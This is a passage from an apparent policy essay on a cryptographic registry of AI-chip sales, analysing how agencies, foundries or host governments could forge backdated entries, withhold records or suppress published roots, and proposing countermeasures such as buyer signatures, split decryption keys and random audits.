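The company can demand an inclusion proof that leads to a root from March 2026. If the foundry did not put the entry under one of those roots at the time, neither the agency nor the foundry can produce one, because they would have to find a new record that matches an old hash. The company doesn't need the foundry's help or any salts of its own. A court only needs a rule that registry entries without a valid proof don't count.

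The agency could have the foundry add the entry to a batch in 2029, perhaps as a correction. The entry would then have a proof, but its root would show that it was three years late. Genuine corrections would look the same, so the agency should have to support any late entry with other evidence, such as an invoice or a bank transfer.

An agency that planned ahead could do more damage. A padded batch with 1,125 real chips has over a million filler leaves. In 2026, the agency could have the foundry replace some of these with records of fake sales to companies it might want to accuse later. In 2029, it could open whichever entry it needed, and the proof would be valid. The false entry would be more convincing than a forged invoice because everyone could see that it dated from 2026.

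Random checks would probably miss 50 false entries among a million leaves. Requiring buyers' signatures would defeat the plan, because the agency could not sign for companies that knew nothing of the sales. A registry that people may use as evidence against owners should therefore require signatures from the start.

### Records that nobody can open

Splitting the salt key among custodians in several countries, as described earlier, would protect the salts but not the records.

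The foundry could also give a complete encrypted copy of each day's batch to each of five countries, perhaps Taiwan, the United States, China and two neutral countries. It would split that day's decryption key among them so that any three could rebuild it. The records would be unrecoverable only if somebody destroyed all five copies or at least three shares of the key.

The files would need little storage. If each record takes up 100 bytes and the foundry pads each day's file to 1,048,576 records so that the file's size doesn't reveal production, a year of files would take up about 38 gigabytes. The custodians could calculate the salts from the salt key, which the foundry would include in the encrypted file.

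The custodians can't read the files, so the foundry could send them random data. To prevent this, the custodians should decrypt the files from a few randomly chosen days each year, rebuild the trees and compare the roots with the published ones. If one file in ten were worthless, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The custodians could run the checks on the kind of computer Baker and colleagues describe, which both sides can confirm is secure and which releases only a small amount of information. It would report only whether the roots matched.

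The copies would also help if the foundry refused to open a record. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could count a refusal to cooperate as both a violation and a sign of a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That makes sense when a government refuses to open its own records. But if TSMC refused during a dispute between the United States and China, neither government could be sure who had pressured it, and it would be unfair to presume either guilty. With foreign copies, three custodians could open the record without TSMC.

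TSMC's customers may not want three foreign governments to be able to rebuild a key and read the records, since those governments could use them for commercial advantage. The custodians should therefore be courts or technical agencies rather than trade ministries. They should also publish a notice whenever they rebuild a key, though three dishonest custodians could still rebuild one in secret.

### Secret orders to the foundry

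A host government could order the foundry to open its records and keep the order secret. Outsiders could not detect this from the roots, which would stay the same. The government would learn which companies had bought which chips, and could use the inclusion proofs to convince others that the information was genuine.

The foundry could limit what it is able to hand over by deleting its own readable records after a few years, when it no longer needed them for warranties or engineering, and leaving only the encrypted copies abroad. The government would then need the help of at least two foreign custodians to read the old records. But the government could order the foundry to keep a secret copy, and nobody outside could check that the foundry had deleted everything. Recent records would also remain exposed. This is the least reliable of the countermeasures, so the foundry should record no more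 about its customers than the registry needs.

A government could order the foundry to stop publishing roots. This would be much easier to notice if the foundry published daily, and witnesses in other countries could announce that a root was missing even if the government had forbidden the foundry to explain. The old roots would remain valid, but new chips would go unrecorded, at a rate of about half a million a month if production were six million processors a year.

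A cleverer government would order the foundry to keep publishing roots over batches that contained only filler. With padding, these batches would look the same as any others, and the witnesses would sign their roots. Buyers who asked for proofs for their new chips would be the first outsiders to notice. If buyers refused to pay until they had a valid proof, the government could not keep new chips out of the registry without also stopping the foundry's sales.
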